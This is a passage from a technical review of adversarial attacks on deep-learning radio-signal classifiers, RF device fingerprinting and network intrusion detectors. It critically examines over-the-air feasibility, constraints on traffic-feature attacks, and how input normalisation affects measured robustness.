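An accuracy of 5.2% means that PGD succeeded on 94.8% of packets at −30 dB, slightly fewer than at −54 dB, even though the perturbation had 250 times the power. The success rate may already have levelled off by −54 dB, with the small difference coming from the choice of test packets, or one of the PSR values could be a misprint. The result at −30 dB is safer to rely on because the paper's full table of correct and incorrect labels supports it.

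Fingerprints may be especially easy to disturb because a network that separates ten nearly identical radios has to respond to very small details, which a small perturbation can imitate or hide. The gap between −54 dB for fingerprints and −10 dB for modulation doesn't measure this effect, however, since one figure describes a spectrogram and the other I/Q samples.

Random noise had almost no effect on any of the three networks at the same PSRs. Noise at −30 dB has a thousandth of the signal's power, and receivers routinely cope with more. A fingerprinting system can therefore pass every test with added noise and still fail against a calculated perturbation of the same strength. Sadeghi and Larsson's comparison with a jammer suggests the same for modulation classifiers.

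In *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on DL-Based IoT Device Identification*, Bao, Lin and colleagues (2021) used cables instead of a wireless channel. They sent signals through eight power amplifiers of the same model, each wired to the receiver, and trained a network to recognise which amplifier a signal came from. The dataset is small, with 200 recordings per amplifier.

FGSM, BIM, PGD and the momentum attack all lowered accuracy as the perturbation budget grew. At an SNR of 15 dB, accuracy settled near 12.5%, or one in eight. Bao and colleagues interpret this as random labelling. But a white-box attack pushes each signal away from its correct label, so it should be able to force accuracy below chance, as PGD did on the LoRa devices. Large perturbations may instead have made the network give every signal the same label. With equal numbers of signals from each amplifier, exactly one in eight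 would then be right.

The two studies by this group found different effects of signal quality on accuracy under attack. Bao and colleagues, working on device fingerprinting, found that accuracy under attack at the same ε was *lower* at an SNR of 15 dB than at 0 dB, even though the network did much better on the cleaner signals when there was no attack. They suggest that noise interferes with the perturbation. Lin and colleagues, working on modulation, found that accuracy under attack rose with the SNR and then levelled off. A higher SNR may therefore make a modulation classifier more accurate under attack but a fingerprinting classifier less accurate.

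### Several small steps against one large step

Iterative attacks usually work better than FGSM when the attacker knows the model. On the LoRa devices, PGD outperformed FGSM by nine percentage points. Lin and colleagues found that average accuracy on modulation signals was about 10% lower under BIM, PGD and the momentum attack than under FGSM, with little difference among the three iterative attacks.

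The advantage disappeared when Lin and colleagues attacked through a surrogate model. At ε = 0.001, all four attacks did little damage, and about the same amount. At ε = 0.002 and an SNR above 0 dB, FGSM and the momentum attack did more damage than BIM and PGD. Dong and colleagues had found much the same pattern with photographs.

Bao and colleagues found a second exception, this time with an attacker who had full knowledge of the model. At an SNR of 0 dB and a step size of 0.0004, the iterative attacks did more damage at small budgets, but FGSM overtook them once the budget passed 0.003. They think this happens because noise in the signal distorts the repeated gradient calculations.

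The step size may be a simpler explanation. An iterative attack can't move a value further than its step size multiplied by its number of steps. Ten steps of 0.0004, for example, can move a value at most 0.004 from its clean value, so raising the budget above that has no effect. FGSM always uses the whole budget. This would also explain why the iterative attacks levelled off at a smaller budget when Bao and colleagues reduced the step size, and why larger steps did more damage. They don't report the number of steps, so the explanation remains a guess. Running the attacks again with enough steps to reach the edge of the budget would show whether it is right.

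### Choosing the wrong label costs power

For their targeted attack, Ma and colleagues used PGD to make packets from all ten LoRa transmitters look like those of device 7. These are the results for the CNN, together with the untargeted attacks:

| Goal | Attack | PSR | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong device | FGSM | −54 dB | 87.2% |
| Any wrong device | PGD | −54 dB | 96.2% |
| Any wrong device | PGD | −30 dB | 94.8% |
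| Device 7 | PGD | −30 dB | 21.3% |
| Device 7 | PGD | −25 dB | 71.6% |
| Device 7 | PGD | −5 dB | 98.9% |

The 21.3% overstates the attack's effect because Ma and colleagues define targeted success as the share of all test packets that the network labels as the target, including packets that really came from it. If a tenth of the packets came from device 7, an attack that did nothing would score about 10%. At a PSR of −5 dB, the attack worked for most choices of target, but the perturbation had nearly a third of the signal's power and was no longer faint. The attack also only made enrolled devices look like one another, whereas an outsider would have to start from a transmitter that the network had never seen.

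In the amplifier experiment, producing a chosen label rather than any wrong one took a similar increase in perturbation. Bao and colleagues used BIM to make signals from the second amplifier look like those of the fourth. A budget of 0.0002 was enough to produce a wrong label, but the network chose the fourth amplifier only at 0.0018, which is nine times the amplitude, or about 19 dB more power. Some amplifiers' signals were easier to disguise than others. Success on signals from the first amplifier rose from 20.0% at a budget of 0.001 to 67.5% at 0.002, but a larger budget helped very little on signals from the seventh.

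A strong perturbation can also damage the message. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, criticise earlier fingerprinting attacks, including those by Ma and colleagues, for reporting success rates but not the effect on bit errors. They ran targeted PGD on the I/Q samples of 12 Bluetooth devices. With ε = 0.05, the attack did only slightly better than guessing, even with full access to the classifier. With ε = 0.25, it succeeded about 63% of the time, but the receiver then decoded 14.63% of the bits wrongly, too many for it to read the packets.

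For impersonation, copying a device's fingerprint can work much better than perturbing the signal along a gradient. In Albousayri and Hamdaoui's attack, a neural network estimates eight of the target's hardware flaws from a captured signal, including its frequency error and I/Q imbalance. The attacker then generates a new signal with the same flaws and any message. When Albousayri and Hamdaoui fed these signals directly to the classifier, it labelled more than 97% of them as the target, although the attacker had no access to the classifier or its receiver. The success rate fell to between 40% and 50% with 31 devices, because more of them had similar flaws.

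### Attacking an unknown fingerprinting network

Ma and colleagues used universal perturbations for the case where the attacker has neither the victim's network nor the packet in advance. Their algorithm, which follows the method from image recognition, goes through the sample packets one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails to fool the surrogate, the algorithm adds a small change that makes it succeed, while keeping the total perturbation within the budget.

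Perturbations fitted to each packet needed less power than universal ones. With full knowledge of the network and a PSR of −40 dB, FGSM and PGD succeeded on nearly all packets for both the LSTM and the GRU, while universal perturbations succeeded on about 80% and 60% respectively. More power raised the success rate of universal perturbations only to 90%, because the network then labelled every packet as coming from the same device and was right about the tenth that did. The attacker can't choose which device this is.

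To test transfer, Ma and colleagues made perturbations on six networks, a larger and a smaller one of each type, and tried them on all six. These are the success rates against four of them:

| Surrogate | Larger CNN | Smaller CNN | Larger LSTM | Larger GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger CNN | 90% | 57.4% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Smaller CNN | 52.3% | 89.9% | 86.1% | 74.5% |
| Larger LSTM | 68.4% | 66.8% | 90% | 90% |
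| Smaller LSTM | 78.5% | 49.4% | 90% | 90% |
| Larger GRU | 78% | 72.9% | 90% | 90% |
| Smaller GRU | 86.8% | 87.1% | 90.1% | 90% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer best between similar designs. This holds for the LSTMs and GRUs, which process a signal as a sequence and between which perturbations transfer almost without loss. The two CNNs are an exception. They differ by only two layers, yet perturbations from the smaller one did worse against the larger one than those from any LSTM or GRU. Apart from each CNN itself, the smaller GRU was the best surrogate for both. An attacker who correctly guesses that the victim uses a CNN may therefore gain nothing by training another CNN. Ma and colleagues give no PSR for this comparison, so some of the 90% figures may only show that the perturbations were strong enough to reach the ceiling.

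Their final test made the attack harder in several ways at once. The attacker trained a surrogate on one group of ten LoRa devices and attacked a network that identified a different group of ten, using packets recorded months later. The perturbation also missed the start of each packet, because an attacker has to detect a transmission before interfering with it. A LoRa packet begins with eight identical signals of about a millisecond each. Ma and colleagues assumed that the attacker would use the first two for timing and lose up to another millisecond before transmitting.

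At a PSR of −18 dB, a perturbation generated using a GRU caused the CNN to misidentify 81.7% of packets (80.5% in the paper's conclusion). Noise of the same power caused errors in about 0.4%. With full knowledge of a CNN and of each packet, FGSM achieved a similar success rate at −54 dB, so an attacker without this knowledge needed about 4,000 times the power (36 dB more).

What Ma and colleagues call "almost no prior knowledge" still includes quite a lot. The attacker knew the radio standard and how the victim converts signals into spectrograms, and trained the surrogate to tell the same number of devices apart. Perturbations aligned with the packet worked better than unaligned ones, whereas random shifts made almost no difference to Sadeghi and Larsson's modulation attack. The LoRa network always receives the same opening sequence in the same position, so it can learn features tied to particular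 moments, and a perturbation aimed at those features has to arrive on time.

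## Can an attacker deliver these perturbations in a real network?

A perturbation that works on stored data can fail when an attacker has to send it. In radio, the air and the receiver's circuits alter the perturbation before it reaches the classifier, which mostly weakens the attack. In network traffic, the attack computes a row of feature values, but the attacker has to send packets. If no packets would produce that row, the attack can't be carried out.

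### What the air does to a perturbation

To use FGSM or BIM over the air, an attacker has to know the signal before it arrives, transmit at the right instant and account for how the channel will alter the perturbation. Universal perturbations don't require knowing the signal in advance, and some tolerate timing errors, but the channel still alters them.

Radio waves reflect off walls and objects, so several copies of a signal reach the receiver and reinforce or partly cancel each other. Engineers call this *fading*. For one I/Q sample, the receiver gets

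received sample = *h*ₜ*x* + *h*ₐ*r* + noise

where *x* is the transmitted sample, *r* is the perturbation, and *h*ₜ and *h*ₐ are the channel gains from the transmitter and the attacker. Each gain strengthens or weakens a sample and rotates it in the I/Q plane.

Rotation can be worse for the attacker than attenuation. If the channel rotates a whole L2 step by an angle θ, the estimated rise in the loss shrinks from ε‖*g*‖₂ to ε‖*g*‖₂ cos θ. A rotation of 60° halves the effect and 90° removes it. At 180°, the perturbation lowers the loss by as much as it should have raised it. At 2.4 GHz, a common WiFi frequency, the wavelength is 12.5 cm, so lengthening the attacker's path by about 6 cm reverses the perturbation.

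Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated these effects in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, using the RadioML 2016.10a dataset and the type of convolutional network that Sadeghi and Larsson had attacked. The attacker's signal loses power over distance, is randomly shadowed by obstacles, and undergoes Rayleigh fading, a standard model for places where no single path dominates. The attacker is ten times the reference distance from the receiver. With the paper's path-loss exponent of 2.7, chosen to represent a city, power normally falls by 27 dB between the reference distance and that distance. The printed formula applies the exponent to amplitude instead, which would make the loss 54 dB.

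At an SNR of 10 dB and a low PNR, Sadeghi and Larsson's attack, which ignores the channel, left accuracy close to its level without an attack. Kim and colleagues tried several ways to compensate, and a small example shows why some work better than others. Suppose the ideal perturbation at the receiver is (1, 1), the gradient is also (1, 1), and the channel gains are 0.1 and −1, so the first value arrives weak and the second arrives reversed. Each strategy may transmit a total energy of 2:

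| Strategy | Transmitted | Received | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the channel | (1, 1) | (0.1, −1) | −0.9 |
| Divide by the gains | (1.41, −0.14) | (0.14, 0.14) | 0.28 |
| Multiply by the gains | (0.14, −1.41) | (0.01, 1.41) | 1.42 |

Dividing by the channel gains restores the perturbation's shape but puts nearly all the power into the value with the weak channel. Multiplying by the gains (or by their complex conjugates, if the gains are complex) corrects the rotation and puts the power where the channel is strong. Multiplying also clearly beat dividing in the simulations, and the untargeted version of the multiplying attack did best at most perturbation-to-noise ratios (PNRs).

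Kim and colleagues then tested attackers with progressively less knowledge and found that knowing the channel mattered more than knowing the signal. A universal perturbation made from 40 recorded signals, with exact knowledge of the channel, did more damage than one fitted to the exact signal by an attacker who knew only the channel's statistics. An attacker without access to the victim's network, using a surrogate of the same design, did about as well as one who knew only the channel's statistics. If the surrogate had one more hidden layer, the attack did only about as well at high PNRs as one that ignored the channel.

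A perturbation made for one receiver also had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel, although Kim and colleagues designed a single perturbation that fooled both. An attacker can estimate the channel to a device from that device's own transmissions on the same frequency, but this doesn't work for a receiver that only listens. The simulations also assume that the perturbation arrives exactly synchronized with the signal.

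### Errors in timing, frequency and phase

An over-the-air attack is easiest when a transmitter perturbs its own signal to hide the modulation from an eavesdropper. The transmitter knows the signal, and the perturbation travels through the same channel as the signal. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* simulated this case with white-box FGSM. The transmitter still doesn't know how noisy the eavesdropper's reception is, where the eavesdropper's 128-sample windows begin or how accurately the eavesdropper has tuned to the signal.

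All three unknowns reduced the attack's effect. At a PSR of −12 dB, starting the window four samples (half a symbol) late raised the classifier's accuracy by 20%. Shifts of more than one symbol did not weaken the attack significantly further. A tuning error of 0.1% of the sample rate, which rotates the signal by about 46° over a window, raised accuracy under attack by about 10%. Accuracy on clean signals was unaffected because the classifier was trained on errors ten times as large.

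Noise sometimes helped the eavesdropper by weakening the attack, as it did for three of the four modulations tested. When the signal used BPSK, a modulation with two phase positions, and the PSR was −8 dB, the attack fooled an eavesdropper with a high SNR nearly every time. An eavesdropper with an SNR of 10 dB still recognised BPSK 20% of the time.

The transmitter also has to get its message through. For BPSK, it needed about 2 dB more power at a PSR of −8 dB, and about 4 dB more at −4 dB, to keep the intended receiver's bit error rate unchanged. The effect was worse for denser modulations. At a PSR of −4 dB, the intended receiver decoded about 16% of 16-QAM bits wrongly even without noise. The attack still hurt the eavesdropper more than the intended receiver in most simulated cases.

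A separate attacker also has the problem of matching the transmitter's phase. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* assumes that the attacker can't do this, and rotates every perturbation by a random angle. Under the straight-line approximation, the effects at any two opposite angles cancel, so a perturbation that works at random angles has to exploit the curvature of the loss. To find such perturbations, the attacker trains a second neural network, called a *generator*, with the random rotations included in training. The generator produces a new universal perturbation each time it runs.

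Against an undefended modulation classifier, the generator did no better than a single universal perturbation, but it did better when the receiver tried to cancel the attack. A receiver can request known test signals, called pilots, and compare them with what arrives to learn a perturbation that the attacker keeps reusing. After the receiver subtracted its estimate, the single perturbation lowered accuracy only from 69% to 67%, while the generator lowered it to 23%. These results are also simulated. The simulations included random phase but no fading, and had no phase-matched attacker for comparison, so they don't show how much losing phase alignment weakens the attack.

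### Filtering

Receivers filter out frequencies outside the band of the signal they want. This weakens FGSM perturbations because the sign function makes them jump between +ε and −ε, which spreads their energy over the whole sampled band. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, measured the effect in simulation, using a classifier of 26 modulations at an SNR of 18 dB and a PSR of −20 dB. A filter that kept 135 kHz of a 200 kHz band cut FGSM's fooling rate from 91.88% to 41.08%, and PGD's from 97.65% to 44.62%.

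The filter lowered the PSR by only about 1.5 dB, which hardly explains such a large drop. The classifier was probably very sensitive to frequencies where the signal has little energy, and the attacks relied on that sensitivity. Wen and colleagues' own attack keeps only the part of the gradient that the filter lets through. Its fooling rate fell only from 92.84% to 90.17%, and stayed above 87% with three other filter designs and two wider bands. Filtering therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can guess the band, and a transmitter hiding its own signal already knows it.

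### An attack through real radios

*Hacking the Waveform* (Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, 2020) tested different attacks on simulated channels and real radios. In the simulations, the attacker knew the network and used its gradients to compute one interfering waveform for a whole set of signals. The waveform didn't have to line up precisely with any of them. It cut the accuracy of a classifier of 24 modulations from 60% to about 20% without fading, and to about 30% with fading at a high SNR. Fading reduced the damage, as in Kim and colleagues' simulations, but the attack still worked.

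For the radio tests, Restuccia and colleagues used an office with 64 antennas hung from the ceiling. They trained a fingerprinting network to tell five radios of the same model apart, and it was right 59% of the time. Five other radios then tried to impersonate them:

| Attacker's signal | Accepted as the chosen radio |
|---|---|
| Its own, unchanged | 20% |
| A replayed recording | 30% |
| Its own, reshaped by a trained filter | up to 97% |

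With five labels, chance alone would give the same 20%. Replaying recordings did little better, whereas the replay attack on four transmitters described earlier succeeded about 96% of the time. How well replay works seems to depend heavily on the radios, the channel and the classifier.

The trained filter replaces each sample with a weighted sum of that sample and earlier ones. With weak limits on the filter, its output passed for the chosen radio 79% of the time, and a version with 20 weights reached 97%. An attacker can therefore fool a fingerprinting network through real hardware, but this doesn't show that FGSM or BIM perturbations still work after transmission. The attacker reshaped its own signal, so it didn't have to match another transmission in time or phase. It also learned from the probabilities the victim's network gave to each label, which a radio attacker would rarely see. Restuccia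 and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use the receiver's acknowledgements instead, but these carry far less information.

### From a table row back to packets

An intrusion detector's input is a row of scaled features computed from packets. A *feature-space* attack changes that row directly, while a *problem-space* attack changes the traffic itself. *Introducing Perturb-ability Score (PS) to Enhance Robustness Against Problem-Space Evasion Adversarial Attacks* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2024) argues that outside attackers are normally limited to problem-space attacks. FGSM, BIM and JSMA compute changes to the row, so an attacker who uses them still has to find packets that produce the changed row.

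Sometimes no packets could produce the perturbed features. BoT-IoT, for example, includes the mean and maximum duration of groups of records. Suppose four records last 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 seconds, so their mean is 2.0 and their maximum is 2.1. If the table scales durations from 0–5 seconds to 0–1, a budget of ε = 0.1 allows each feature to change by half a second. If the loss rises with the mean and falls as the maximum grows, FGSM raises the mean to 2.5 seconds and lowers the maximum to 1.6. A mean can't exceed the maximum, but the detector still assigns the row a label.

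Other changes are possible only with side effects. An attacker can lengthen packets by padding them, but can't shrink them below the data they have to carry. Splitting the data over more packets lowers the mean packet length, but raises the packet count and the total number of bytes. Ten packets with a total of 5,000 bytes have a mean length of 500. If the attacker spreads the same data over 20 packets and each new one needs a 40-byte header, the total rises to 5,400 bytes and the mean falls to 270. The attacker therefore can't lower the mean while keeping the packet count the same. elShehaby and Matrawy describe a similar conflict in timing, where an attacker can't lengthen a flow while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions.

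An attacker has almost no control over some features, including the victim's address, the columns that summarise other connections, and the length of the server's replies, which depends mostly on the server.

The traffic also has to remain harmful. A flood thinned until it looks normal may no longer be a flood. Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025), in *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, suggest that this kind of distortion may account for many published misclassifications. They applied two common attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic and concluded that lessons from feature-space attacks, including those about defences, should be treated with "extreme caution". Their objection applies even to rows that real packets could produce, because those rows may no longer describe the attack named by their label.

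### Evasions that contradict themselves

Espindola, Santin and colleagues, in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), counted how often attacks produce rows that contradict themselves. They trained a neural network on UNSW-NB15, a public set of normal and malicious traffic, using 24 timing features and 25 traffic-volume features. They then attacked 4,788 denial-of-service records that the network had detected, at 14 budgets from 0.00001 to 0.1 of the scaled feature range. Their PGD used 30 steps and no random start, so it amounts to BIM. For FGSM, they tried progressively longer steps up to the budget and kept the first that worked.

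Eight checks looked for contradictions, such as a mean packet length outside the range from minimum to maximum, or two columns that record the same byte total but disagree. Every clean record passed the checks that applied to it. At the largest budget, the attacks did as follows, with the last column calculated from the published counts:

| Features changed | Attack | Evaded detection | Evaded and passed the checks |
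|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.5% | 60.2% |
| Timing | PGD | 60.0% | 26.2% |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.4% | 0.9% |
| Volume | PGD | 81.3% | 0.02% |
| Both | FGSM | 60.8% | 0.9% |
| Both | PGD | 80.8% | 0.1% |

PGD on the volume features evaded detection most often, in 3,895 cases. Only one of those rows passed the checks, so the attack ranks last by consistent evasions.

The timing results are probably much less favorable to the attacker than they look. Most of the checks concern bytes and packet lengths, and none compares the minimum, mean and maximum gap between packets. All the timing contradictions came from flows in which the server never replied but the attack had added timing values for replies. An attacker could avoid that error by leaving those columns unchanged. Further checks on the gaps might reject many of the rows that passed.

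Espindola and colleagues found that correlations between features generally moved further from their original values as the perturbation budget ε grew. But when FGSM perturbed both groups of features, fewer records evaded detection once ε exceeded 0.05. The search method may partly explain this drop. It divided every budget into 30 steps, so larger budgets had coarser steps, which could skip a perturbation that a finer search would have found.

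Espindola and colleagues also examined records whose features the program computed after the timing and packet lengths had changed. All of these records passed the checks, even after the largest changes, as expected, because the program calculates every column from the same packets. The comparison covered only the structure of the data, so it doesn't show that the altered traffic would evade the detector.

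### Attacks that respect the rules of traffic

Researchers can build such rules into the attack. Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, use four kinds:

- Some features, such as the protocol and the state of the connection, must not change.
- Each value must be possible. A packet's time-to-live field, for example, can't exceed 255.
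- Related features must stay related, so the average gap between packets has to match the flow's duration and packet count.
- The mean and spread of each feature must stay close to those of the original data.

They tested these rules on UNSW-NB15 and on IoT-23, which contains traffic from infected and uninfected IoT devices. The attacks were DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's method, and a black-box method that estimates gradients from the detector's outputs. The rules significantly affected the success of the white-box attacks. With or without the rules, how well the samples transferred depended on how similar the two models were.

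Their procedure first runs an ordinary attack and then moves the result to a row that obeys the rules, which may undo some of the useful changes. An attacker who searches only among valid rows might do better. Adaptive JSMA, described by elShehaby and Matrawy, comes closer to such a search. It can raise or lower each feature, depending on which direction brings the row closer to the target label while obeying the rules. Citing the study that used Adaptive JSMA, Alhussien and colleagues suggest that the constraints of network traffic may not by themselves make detectors more robust.

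The rules can be wrong if they are based on a mistaken understanding of network traffic. Alhussien and colleagues give DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses, combined with the protocol TCP as an example of invalid traffic. But real DNS servers use TCP for some requests, so a rule against this combination would exclude possible attacks. Even when a row obeys every rule, the attacker still has to find packets that produce it and send them without spoiling the original attack.

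### How far the worst-case argument goes

The usual argument for white-box, direct-access tests is that they measure the worst case. If a classifier withstands an attacker who can change its input at will, it should withstand any weaker attacker. These tests also need few resources and are repeatable, so they are convenient for comparing defences.

This argument is largely sound for radio. An attacker with direct access could add any perturbation that reaches the classifier after fading, filtering and delay. The strongest direct attack is therefore at least as damaging as any over-the-air attack with the same received power. But FGSM is often not the strongest direct attack, so resisting it doesn't show that a classifier can withstand the worst case. A successful direct attack also doesn't show how much power, timing accuracy or channel knowledge an attacker would need in the field.

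A small ε makes sense for images because people might notice a larger change, but this argument is much weaker for traffic because nobody compares a row of flow features with its original. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that a problem-space attacker can therefore change features by far more than the usual budgets allow. For example, a delay that triples a flow's duration may lie well outside an L∞ budget of 0.1 and still leave the attack working. The feature-space test then includes many rows that real traffic can't produce, while leaving out some of the changes an attacker could make.

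It can also mislead a comparison of defences. Suppose a defender adds a filter that rejects any row failing Espindola and colleagues' checks. The evasion rate for PGD on the volume features would fall from 81.3% to 0.02%, but the filter would reject none of the records they made by changing packets, because all of those passed the checks. Alhussien and colleagues' results give some evidence that this problem affects real defences. Training on adversarial samples made most of their detectors more robust to unconstrained attacks, but gave only some resilience against attacks that obeyed the rules of traffic.

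## Does normalising the input protect a classifier or weaken it?

Most of the classifiers described so far rescale their input before passing it to the network. Rescaling by fixed constants can't make a given network stronger or weaker against attack, but it changes how large a perturbation a given ε allows. Ibitoye and colleagues concluded in 2019 that rescaling makes an intrusion detector easier to attack, but their experiment doesn't establish this, because the two sides of their comparison may have allowed perturbations of very different sizes.

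### Three ways to rescale an input

*Min-max scaling* maps the smallest value of a feature in the training data to 0 and the largest to 1:

*z* = (*x* − min) / (max − min)

If a column of packet rates runs from 0 to 10,000 per second, a rate of 2,500 becomes 0.25. *Standardisation* uses the feature's mean μ and standard deviation σ instead:

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

If flows last 2 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, a 3-second flow has a normalised value of 2. Engineers normally compute the mean and standard deviation from the training data alone and then keep them fixed.

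A network starts training with weights of similar size for every input, so a feature with values in the thousands would dominate one measured in fractions of a second. Alatawi used min-max scaling to prevent this. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* used standardisation for two further reasons. It keeps gradients at a consistent size during training, and it makes the effects of a perturbation comparable across features. The last reason concerns testing the attack rather than improving the detector.

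*Power normalisation* of a radio signal divides every I and Q value in a window by the same number:

*z* = *x* / √*P*

where *P* is the average of I² + Q² over the window. Received power depends heavily on distance and says little about the modulation. *Deep Learning for Spectrum Sensing* (2019) normalises energy before detecting signals because energy had minimal effect in its simulations, because the structure of the modulation shows more clearly without it, and because a network that ignores energy should still work when the background noise changes. The receiver computes *P* afresh for each window, whereas the constants for a traffic table stay the same for every row.

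### The 2019 comparison

Ibitoye and colleagues ran their final experiment without feature normalisation, using the same BoT-IoT table and the same two network designs. Both detectors were significantly less accurate on clean traffic than with normalisation, but they resisted the adversarial samples better. The researchers show these results only in charts, and they don't say which scaling method they used in the other experiments or give a value for ε.

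Ibitoye and colleagues believed they were the first to show that normalising the input makes a detector less resistant to attack. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) repeats the finding as a trade-off for designers of IoT detectors. Another survey, *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning in Network Security* (2019), appears to misreport it, saying that normalisation *increased* robustness in the same experiment.

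### A scaler doesn't hide the gradient

Min-max scaling and standardisation both subtract a constant from each feature and divide by a positive constant. Call the divisor *s*ᵢ for feature *i*. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the raw feature is the gradient with respect to the scaled feature divided by *s*ᵢ:

∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ = (1/*s*ᵢ) × ∂*L*/∂*z*ᵢ

The scaler divides each feature by a positive number *sᵢ*, which doesn't change the sign of the gradient, so FGSM moves every feature in the same direction whether the attacker works before or after the scaler. BIM also passes through the same points if an attacker working on the raw row multiplies each feature's budget and step size by *sᵢ*. A white-box attacker can therefore attack the scaled row and convert the result back, or treat the scaler as the network's first layer and attack the raw row.

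An engineer can remove the scaler and adjust the first layer's weights and biases so that the network takes raw features but gives the same output as before for every possible row. For example, a weight of 3 on the scaled packet rate becomes a weight of 0.0003 on the raw rate, with a small correction to the unit's bias. The network's robustness is unchanged, but an experimenter who attacked both versions with "ε = 0.1" would probably get very different results.

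### What an ε of 0.1 means before and after scaling

Take a detector that reads a packet rate from 0 to 10,000 per second and a mean duration from 0 to 5 seconds, both with min-max scaling. Suppose that the gradient with respect to the scaled features is (4, 2), and that the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. The FGSM step with ε = 0.1 depends on where the attacker applies it:

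| | After scaling | Before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Change in packet rate | 1,000 per second | 0.1 per second |
| Change in mean duration | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Estimated rise in the loss | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the correct label | 0.49 | 0.86 |

With two labels, the first attack succeeds and the second fails, although both use the same network, row and nominal budget. The second attack changes the packet rate by only a hundred-thousandth of its range. To match the first, it would need 10,000 times the budget for packet rate and five times the budget for duration.

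The bias reverses for a feature whose range is smaller than 1, because a raw change of 0.1 is then a larger share of the range. But many of the columns that Ibitoye and colleagues list should have wide ranges. Their table has about 3.6 million rows, so its row identifier may run into the millions, and a start time recorded in seconds since 1970 would be about 1.5 billion. An attack with a small ε on raw values could barely change these columns relative to their ranges. If Ibitoye and colleagues used the same ε in both experiments, the attack on the detectors without normalisation was far weaker, which alone could explain their apparent resistance, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

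Scaling also changes the direction of the L2 step and the saliency-map attack (JSMA), because both use the sizes of the derivatives. In the example, the raw gradient is (0.0004, 0.4), so an L2 step on raw values changes almost only duration, although packet rate matters more on the scaled row. JSMA would also rank duration first if these numbers were derivatives of the target output. The effect of its step size θ would also depend on scaling, since a θ of 1 adds only one packet per second to a raw rate.

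Two detectors that both normalise their input may still face different attacks at the same ε. Suppose most flows are slow, so the packet rate has a standard deviation of only 200 despite its range of 10,000. An ε of 0.1 then means 1,000 packets per second under min-max scaling and 20 under standardisation. *TabAttackBench* (2025), which compares attacks on tabular data, uses ε = 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD because that value was chosen most often across its models and datasets. But it warns that direct comparisons between models and datasets would be unsound because the most suitable ε varies so much.

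### How a poorly trained detector can look robust

Unequal budgets may not be the whole explanation. Ibitoye and colleagues presumably trained new networks on the raw data, and these would have learned different weights. Training on raw columns could make a network rely on the features with the largest numbers, or it could leave the network having learned very little.

A useless detector can be perfectly robust by some measures. One that labels every record "DDoS" keeps its 52.5% accuracy on Ibitoye and colleagues' test set under any attack. A detector given unscaled inputs that behaved somewhat like this would start with poor accuracy and lose little under attack, which is the pattern they describe. A drop in accuracy therefore means little without the accuracy before and after the attack. A better measure is the share of correctly classified records that the attack turns into errors, calculated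 separately for each label.

Large raw inputs can also make the attack fail. A row with values in the millions can produce enormous differences between the logits. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, a gap of more than about 104 makes the lower-scoring label's probability round to exactly zero. If this happens to every wrong label, the computed gradient of the loss is zero, so its sign is also zero and FGSM returns the row unchanged. There may still be adversarial samples near the row, which an attack on the logits could find. The paper doesn't show that this happened, but an experimenter could check by counting the rows with a zero gradient.

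### A fair test

A fair comparison would fix the budget in raw units before any scaling. Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, does this for networks that predict gold prices from chart images. The budget always refers to the original pixel values, and where a network reads standardised images, the attack converts the budget to match. The same method would work for a traffic table:

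1. Choose a budget *b*ᵢ for each feature in its own units, such as 100 packets per second and 0.05 seconds.
2. Train one network on raw data and another on normalised data, several times each, and tune the training separately so that both are as accurate as possible on clean traffic.
3. Attack the raw network with the budgets *b*ᵢ, and the normalised one with *b*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ. Convert the step sizes in the same way, and use the same number of steps and restarts.
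4. Convert every adversarial sample back to raw units, check that it is within the budget and the valid range, and run it through the complete detector.
5. Repeat with larger budgets until the attacks succeed on nearly every row.

A third network, the normalised one with its scaler absorbed into the first layer as described above, would be a useful control. It must give the same results as the original normalised network, so any difference would mean the test was faulty. If the network trained on raw data still lost less accuracy at every budget, from a similar starting accuracy, normalisation would have harmed robustness through its effect on training. If that advantage disappeared, unequal budgets would probably explain the 2019 result.

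Matched budgets can still be unrealistic. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) argues that changing all features equally doesn't produce realistic samples in fields such as malware detection, where features depend on one another. Erdemir and colleagues trained classifiers for malware, credit risk and spam on perturbations that varied between features, and found that these classifiers were more robust to real-world attacks. A traffic experiment could likewise allow large changes to packet rate and none to the victim's address.

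No published study appears to have tested whether normalising the input protects or weakens a wireless or IoT classifier, or to have proposed it as a defence against FGSM, BIM or JSMA in these systems, so there are no success rates to report. The gap is clearest for traffic data, including in work from 2025 and 2026. A recent paper on radio signals or fingerprinting may contain such a test.

Recent studies of intrusion detectors treat scaling as routine preparation. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, tested about 2,200 configurations with different depths, feature sets, activation functions and dropout settings. They standardised the numerical features in every configuration, so their results can't settle the question. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*,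 also standardised their data and attacked with ε = 0.3, or 0.3 standard deviations. An undefended network's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5% under FGSM and 8.9% under PGD. Standardisation wasn't enough to protect the network, but without an unscaled network for comparison, the result doesn't show whether it weakened it.

### Power normalisation scales the perturbation too

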